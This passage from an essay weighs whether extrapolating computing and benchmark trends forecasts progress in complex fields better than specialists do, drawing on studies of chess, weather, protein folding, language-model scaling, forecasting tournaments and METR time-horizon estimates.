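Grove and Meehl answer all 17 objections before discussing why clinicians resist formulas. They want to avoid the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from instead of whether it is true. They then suggest two motives. If a formula and two supervised social workers could do the work of 20, the other 18 would have good reason to worry. Even people whose jobs were safe might not enjoy learning that their most prized skill was easy to replace. But Grove and Meehl think the biggest cause is poor scientific training rather than any motive, since many clinicians had never heard of the studies.

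People with a professional interest in a claim can still be right about it. Radiologists who doubted that their profession would soon disappear had an obvious interest in saying so, and the profession kept growing. If their interest counts against them, the same must apply to Ledley, who was raising money for his own centre, and to Amodei, whose company sells the technology he expects to transform biology. Discounting everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone to listen to, because the people who know most about a field or a technology usually earn their living from it.

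Motives are more useful for deciding which claims to check first, and for recognising evidence that somebody would have preferred not to find. Many researchers who compared clinicians with formulas had hoped the clinicians would win. Meehl was one of them, and in 1959 he published a study he had designed in the hope of finding cases where they did.

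## How much complex fields gain from more computing

Thompson and colleagues examined whether chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration had improved as their computers did. They measured computing power by the number of operations the machines could perform. Earlier studies had mostly used organisations' spending on computers, which is a poor measure because a dollar buys more computing every year.

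### Five fields

The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' ratings are based on games against people until 2006 and on games against one another after that, because people could no longer keep up. The Go data begin in 1990 because there is little record of how much computing earlier programs used. Both games use Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

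The weather data came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency behind most US forecasts. The team compared the average error in NOAA's forecasts of daily high and low temperatures with the capacity of NOAA's computers. For proteins, the team used CASP, a competition in which researchers predict protein shapes and are scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their predictions match the shapes found by experiment.

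In each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The line's slope is the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing | Variation explained | Yearly growth in computing | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
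| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 51% | 22 |
| Temperature seven days ahead | 0.30°F less error | 73% | 51% | 18 |
| Protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% | 33 |

Weather forecasting is the most useful case for judging claims that computing trends will not reach complex fields, because weather is clearly complex and the records go back decades. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

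The protein result is much weaker. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from the competition but could work out the computing used in only five cases, two of which were versions of AlphaFold. With so few data points, the growth rate of 145% a year is little more than a guess.

Oil companies send shock waves into the ground and compute the structure of the rock from the echoes, which helps them avoid drilling dry wells. BP's success rate in unexplored offshore areas rose by 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing. With computing held constant, it fell by 14 points a year because drillers had used up the easier sites. Growth of 70% a year in BP's computing would have added about 10 points a year, too little to offset that decline.

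These figures cannot hold for long, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. BP's computing grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which on the fitted line would have added more than 200 percentage points to its success rate. The team had planned to study four companies, but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its recorded success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100%. The result is decent evidence that computing helped BP, but gives little indication of how much.

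### Why exponential growth gives steady gains

The fitted lines have the form

P = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where *P* is performance, *C* is computing power and *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase. If computing grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and so does performance. In chess, growth of 38% a year gives 242 × log₁₀(1.38), or about 34 Elo points a year.

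Making a chess program 500 points stronger takes 10 to the power 500/242, or about 117, times as much computing. At 38% a year, computing grows that much in roughly 15 years. Another 500 points would take another 117-fold increase, so a gain of 1,000 points takes about 14,000 times the original computing and roughly 30 years.

In chess, the number of positions multiplies with every move a program looks ahead, but each further move makes the program only somewhat stronger. Weather forecasters face a similar problem when they divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes. They would like boxes one kilometre wide, which would need about 2,000 times as much computing. At NOAA's growth rate, reaching that much computing would take 18 years. On the fitted line, it would reduce the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about 1.1°F, unless the rapid growth of small errors limited the improvement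 first.

How small these gains look depends partly on the units. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and a program that gains 242 points from ten times the computing has an expected score of about 80% against its old version. That is a bigger improvement than "242 points" makes it look. Temperature errors are measured on a linear scale, so a third of a degree is the same small amount at any level.

Thompson and colleagues estimate that 1% more computing improves performance by 0.02% to 0.11%, depending on the field. They compare this with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, for which typical estimates are that 1% more raises national output by 0.25% to 0.4%. A small increase in computing does very little, and computing has mattered so much only because its quantity has grown so fast.

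### Faster machines or better programs

Two things that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. To guard against this, the team repeated the analysis using the changes from one observation to the next. The effect in Go held up well, at 209 points. In oil drilling it fell by half, and in three-day weather forecasts by about a third. For forecasts four to seven days ahead it was no longer statistically significant. In chess it fell from 242 points to 93, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The team points out that the test is harsh, because programmers may need years to make good use of a new machine.

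Experiments inside the fields provide better evidence that computing causes the improvement. Before buying a computer, NOAA's forecasters can let a model run for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Thompson added in MIT News' *Q&A* that NOAA's performance "really jumps" when it installs a bigger machine.

Computing does help, but the fitted lines may still overstate its effect by including gains from better algorithms. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing adds 170 Elo points in chess, and that better algorithms add another 10 points every year. If computing grows 38% a year, faster machines add about 24 points a year, bringing the total annual gain to 34. A line fitted to these results would show about 240 points for each tenfold increase in computing and would explain nearly all of the variation, even though algorithms had produced 30% of the gain.

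Thompson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that algorithms mattered a great deal. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) ran thousands of games between Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, and slowed-down versions of itself, then worked out how well it would have played on old computers. On a desktop PC with a 486 chip from 1994, it would have matched Kasparov. Three years later, Deep Blue needed 480 specialised chess chips to do the same. Hippke estimates that better algorithms were worth 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, or about ten years of hardware progress.

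That experiment makes the old machines look slightly better than they were, because Hippke did not reduce the memory to what they would have had. The modern program's advantage also shrank on even slower computers, where no algorithm can do much. And Stockfish's developers could test their ideas on modern computers, which nobody had in 1994.

An appendix to the Thompson study describes an experiment in which a University of Washington group gave its protein-folding program more computing without changing the program or the proteins. For the hardest proteins, the appendix's text reports an improvement of 3% for each tenfold increase in computing, but its table suggests about a tenth of that. Both figures are well below the 6.7 points in the main analysis, which compared different programs.

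The 49% to 94% in the main results is therefore best read as the share associated with computing plus the programming needed to exploit it. Thompson similarly told MIT News that users have to keep redesigning their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more power. Go, which had the lowest share, also had an unusually important new algorithm in 2006, Monte Carlo tree search, which greatly improved its programs. In 2008, the makers of the Go program MoGo ran the new method on supercomputers.

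### Evidence from language models

Language models now provide far more data than chess does. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training with ten times the computing multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that answered half the questions correctly would therefore get about 69% right with ten times the computing, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times.

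Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements shared across the industry reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, while the computing used to train the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. Performance follows the logarithm of computing, so the two are best compared in tenfold increases, 3.7 from more computing and about 0.9 from shared improvements. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the leading models to computing. Better methods mattered much more below the frontier. The smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest score at the end of the period needed one-fiftieth of the computing that the smallest such model needed at the start.

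Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They too found that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing, but they attribute more of the improvement to algorithms. The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, and the researchers estimate that better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 units of that.

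Much of the disagreement seems to come from which models the researchers compared. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that the computing behind leading models grew about fourfold a year. Mertens and colleagues measured growth from Llama 2, an early model from Meta, to GPT-4.5, an exceptionally large one from OpenAI. Their data end before GPT-5, which scores far higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho's scale. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Some of GPT-5's advantage comes from computing for longer when it answers, which training figures don't count.

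Estimates of how fast AI methods are improving vary widely. Ho and colleagues calculate that the training computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their results range from no improvement to a factor of 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with a range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, suggests a still higher figure. Because these estimates differ so much, nobody can say precisely how much of AI's progress comes from more computing and how much from better methods.

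It may not be possible to separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from more computing. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain had come from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten.

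Most of the rest came from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage grows with the amount of computing. In the researchers' experiments, it needed 8 times less computing than an LSTM to reach a low standard and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that even an early version would have an advantage of about 350 times at the computing budgets of 2023, which are far larger than any they tested. With a very small computing budget, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same time. A better algorithm may therefore look unimpressive until it is run on a large scale.

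Part of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in text had the same effect as 12 times as much computing, and improvements in methods the same effect as 3.7 times as much. Because these gains overlapped, their combined effect was about 15 times. Patel and Han warn that large models may depend less on carefully chosen text because they have room to absorb poorer material. Still, the finding fits Rogers's argument about the human knowledge in the training text.

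### The price of the next improvement

Matching what computers can already do is getting cheaper, but going further is getting more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of a given level of AI performance by about a factor of three each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers, but the company is also training larger models.

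A weather service with a fixed budget needs cheaper chips to improve its forecasts. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 2.46 years, the long-run rate for GPUs, it will grow tenfold in about eight years, enough for another third of a degree of accuracy. If chips stopped getting cheaper, that third of a degree would cost ten times the present budget, and the next a hundred times.

AI faces the same problem. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. They argue that this length grows in proportion to the growth of computing, partly because researchers need computing to find better algorithms. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing, they calculate that AI could reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. Their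 model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone, an assumption that many researchers dispute.

People who expect computing to transform complex fields can fairly point to weather forecasting, which it has helped improve for half a century. Specialists who say computing cannot help their subject at all need a better reason than its complexity. But specialists can fairly reply that each further improvement takes many times more computing than the last, so progress would slow badly if growth in computing did. They can also say that Thompson and colleagues chose fields that already relied on computers and had results that were easy to score, which may not be true of the specialists' own fields.

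Scientists in these fields can also ask who would pay for the computing. By the study's estimates, an offshore oil well costs about $650 million on average, and each of the four oil companies had a supercomputer more powerful than the one NOAA used for national weather forecasts. A linguist with a research grant can't afford computing on that scale until the price falls.

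## Whether trend lines forecast better than specialists

The lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted show how performance rose with computing in the past. Forecasters can extend a line like that or ask a specialist. People have done both since at least the 1960s, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed to compare the results.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (2002). Each expert scored every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as correct if its average score was 2 or lower.

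The judges passed about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication, but half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included health, biotechnology and aerospace. They gave some of their best marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

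Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing easier to predict than other subjects. This seems plausible, because a forecaster in 1967 mainly had to believe that computers would keep getting cheaper to expect them in every business, while someone forecasting hibernation had no similar trend to extend. A doctor or an aerospace engineer who answered "not by 2000" to every item in their own field would have been right at least half the time.

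The exercise did not compare trend lines with specialists directly. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that nobody polled experts about the same hundred items in 1967, so it is hard to judge how good the results are. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were also too vague to grade well. Muehlhauser is more certain that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts and about 45% came true.

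Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasting methods in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Of the nine forecast features they examined, only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, while expert forecasts had the most predicted events that happened. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

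That favours trend lines over a specialist who says "much later", because the disagreement is about a date. It is less useful for judging a specialist who says "never". An expert can be good at picking things that will happen and still be bad at ruling things out. The study also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so neither cautious nor enthusiastic forecasts should be distrusted as a rule.

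### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Thomas Watson, the chairman of IBM, is famous for supposedly saying in 1943 that the world needed about five computers. Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read forecasts published between the mid-1940s and 1964 to see whether such pessimism was normal. Their 2004 paper, summarised in the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, found that experts failed to see the potential of computers only before 1950. In the 1950s they became wildly optimistic, but they did not look foolish, because sales soared too. From 1958 they were fairly realistic.

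Optimistic forecasts of what computers could do fared worse than optimistic forecasts of how many computers people would buy. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In 1965 he added that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, and the theorem prediction took 39, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996.

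Simon was a specialist who had helped to write one of the first programs that proved theorems in logic. He reasoned from that early success because nobody had yet measured a rate of progress that he could extend. A trend line would have given him a more accurate forecast. Thompson and colleagues' figures imply that chess programs gained about 34 rating points a year, a rate that comes from data that did not exist in 1967. In that year, when Simon's ten years ran out, a leading program had a rating of roughly 1,500, about 1,300 points below Kasparov's in 1997. At 34 points a year, programs would have closed that gap in 38 years, by 2005. That date is eight years too late, a smaller error than Simon's, which was thirty years too early.

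Chip engineers spent decades making the opposite mistake. In a 1995 paper on optical lithography, the business scholar Rebecca Henderson described how specialists kept predicting the end of the technique and kept being wrong. Optical lithography prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated piece of silicon. The smallest detail it can print is roughly

smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ aperture

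where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* depends on the coating, the mask and the skill of the manufacturer. With light of 436 nanometres, an aperture of 0.3 and a *k* of 0.8, the limit is about 1,200 nanometres. Many engineers in the early 1980s expected to need X-rays or beams of electrons to go much smaller.

The formula was right, but specialists had treated its numbers as more fixed than they were. Later machines used light of 193 nanometres, an aperture of 1.35 and a *k* of about 0.28, which gives 40 nanometres. Of that 29-fold improvement, the shorter wavelength contributed a factor of only a little over two, and better lenses and processes contributed the rest. Henderson argues that specialists judged the limit by the components and customers of their own day. Kurzweil makes a similar complaint, that they look only one step ahead.

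Engineers were right about a different limit, on processor speed. Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors could also switch faster without making the chip hotter, so processors sped up with every generation. Engineers widely expected this to stop, and it did in about 2005. Doubling a typical 2003 speed of 3 billion cycles a second every two years would give more than 8 trillion for 2026, but ordinary processors still run at a few billion. The number of components on a chip kept growing, so a forecaster needed to know, as the engineers did, which of the two trends depended on something that was about to run out.

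### Two grades for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster who uses trend lines, and people who have graded his forecasts disagree widely about how accurate they are. He reviewed 147 of them himself and judged 115 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in total. Someone who checked a Wikipedia list of his forecasts, which an admiring article had cited to support the 86% figure, found that 7% were correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged about two fifths of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 to be true or mostly true, and about a quarter of those for 2019.

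The graders did not all assess the same forecasts. Kurzweil chose his own 147, while Wikipedia's editors picked the ones they found notable, which tend to be bolder. Kurzweil also gave credit for events that arrived a year or two late, which is generous for a forecast about a particular year but hardly matters to somebody who wants to know roughly what is coming. Armstrong's result is probably the most useful of the three because the graders had not made the forecasts.

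Two of his forecasts, the first correct and the second wrong, show what separates his successes from his failures. In 1990 he extrapolated the improvement in chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000, which Deep Blue did in 1997. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, fast enough that a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking.

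Life expectancy was rising each year by about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries preventing early deaths. Extending the American rate would have predicted a gain of two years by 2011, which is close to what happened. Kurzweil started from too high a rate and then assumed that it would accelerate. Unlike his chess forecast, which was ordinary trend extrapolation, his life expectancy forecast relied on his theory that progress in general speeds up.

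### Tournaments

A tournament is a fairer test than a few famous forecasts, which anybody can pick to support either side, because the organisers put the same questions to everyone beforehand. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades and published the results in 2005. Most of the questions asked whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. The specialists did only slightly better than giving every answer an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that assumed the recent trend would continue. They were hardly more accurate in their own subjects than in others.

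In a later tournament paid for by the US intelligence agencies, Tetlock and his colleagues found that some people forecast consistently well, and called the top 2% superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought superforecasters and specialists together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade one another. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

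Both groups badly underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of school and university subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). A fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
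|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. On the Olympiad question, the 2.3% forecast scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the 8.6% forecast scores about 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

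One such miss proves little, since an event with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 tries. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although they are not independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them.

By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the specialists 60 times as much.

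Specialists in AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own subjects than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. These specialists did not think their own subjects were exceptionally slow. But most claims that a field is an exception come from biologists or linguists talking about computers, and the tournament did not ask biologists how soon AI would transform biology.

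As individuals, neither group beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median did slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The institute warns that both simple methods benefited from the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

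Trend extrapolation also needs past data to extend. A forecaster in 2022 could plot AI scores on the MATH benchmark, but AI had no history of Olympiad medals. Forecasting a medal therefore meant deciding which measured trend, if any, could help predict one, and simple methods are supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

### Forecasting the length of tasks

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters. The institute soon found the same error as in 2022. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 thought the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a difficult programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader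 pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, so that score came from solving five.

LEAP's forecasts about METR's time horizon are a better test of trend lines, because METR had already published a trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has each AI model try each task several times and fits a curve, which one can write as

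p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. If *b* is 1, for example, it is a quarter of *h*. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and a model usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person does.

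METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months would take it to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for that date of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters.

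The forecasters almost exactly matched the long-run trend, whether or not they calculated it, but that trend underestimated progress. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A doubling time of four months, which fits recent models better, would have given 6.4 hours for the end of the year.

The same people predicted slower progress than the trend when they looked further ahead. The experts' median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The seven-month trend gets there in September 2027. The experts' two answers imply that the horizon would double in seven months during 2026 and then take two and a half years or more to double again. This fits Kurzweil's claim that experts underestimate exponential growth, but the forecasters may also have had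 a good reason, since the spending on computing that drives the trend cannot keep growing at its present rate.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake while trying to follow the trend. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Weeks later, the next model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

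### What the trend measures

METR had too few long tasks by then to measure the best models well, and since May it has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

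Equal steps on METR's chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Other things being equal, a forecaster who extended the line from the years when models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would have expected too much progress beyond it, but progress did not slow.

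In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

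Ramez Naam, who argued in his earlier essay that designing minds would get increasingly hard, thinks this gap invalidates the popular forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks AI completes inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

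A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, it would trail the benchmark by 20 months at the recent rate, or about three years at the older one. That would delay the forecasts but not refute them. But Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Five months of data from one company is too little to settle this, but Naam is right that a trend line can predict a benchmark well and still be a poor guide to the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

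### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by various dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports a median of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters for this happening by 2030. The experts gave 60% by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

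The forecasters had no trend line to follow here. People had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes in 2000. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−5/25), or 18%. The panel's answer was close to this, although nobody has shown that the panel reasoned this way. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, thought even this rate was too high because the problems were already about a hundred years old on average.

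Mayland nevertheless gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, since Hassabis had an obvious interest in saying it. A rival company solved one first, but as a forecast for AI in general, the remark was off by only a few months. On this question, Hassabis did better than both the outside experts and the historical rate.

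LEAP's forecasts may still be scored as correct. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland had read the rules and gave only 2% for 2027. The proof appeared in November 2026, too late to meet that deadline. The institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. If it takes as long again, the answer for 2030 will also be "no", even though AI helped to solve the problem in 2026.

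The forecasting site Metaculus has a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI system to solve one of the problems independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast, from 17 forecasters, is December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude through part of the work, so the proof may not qualify. Both forecasters and specialists who say that AI has not "really" done something can often find a definition under which they are correct.

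### The revisions of 2026

The largest changes of mind in 2026 concerned AI research itself. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in the first year was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At the 65% pace, AI would take over the researchers' work between late 2027 and mid-2029.

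The group's own forecasts also shifted. Its first milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lose all its software engineers than stop using it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had relied on METR's time horizons for these dates but was growing unhappy with that measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace the engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they added other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers, and the dates hardly changed.

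METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability below 4% for such a speed-up by November.

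The update's authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. To check these dates, they extended several trend lines, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and the speed-up its employees report. Most pointed to the second half of 2027, and one pointed to mid-2028.

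Most of the trend lines depend on what happened inside one company during one year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Outsiders also cannot check the main estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing how badly their model had done, but they moved their dates back and then forward again within two years, which shows how sensitive such extrapolations are to the latest few data points.

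Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutton, also revised his forecast that month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. He is extending a trend from one field to others, a step that people who make exceptionalism claims reject.

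Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is not persuaded. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. When the institute asked LEAP's experts in the spring, they expected even slower progress. They gave an 80% chance that AI able to outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, their median date was 2050.

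These forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, and the next two years will not fully settle the disagreement. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is a 50% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. Erdil gives 20%, and his figure allows a year longer. If such AI arrives before 2028, the project will have given that outcome at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. If it does not, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability the project did, which would be a reason to trust him somewhat more about 2040 but far from proof that he is right.

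## Fields said to be out of reach that gave way

Specialists in translation, weather forecasting, protein structure and mathematics have all argued that computers would not soon do the central work of their field. Computers now do much of that work. The claims held for anywhere from less than two years to about sixty.

### Translation and the box in the pen

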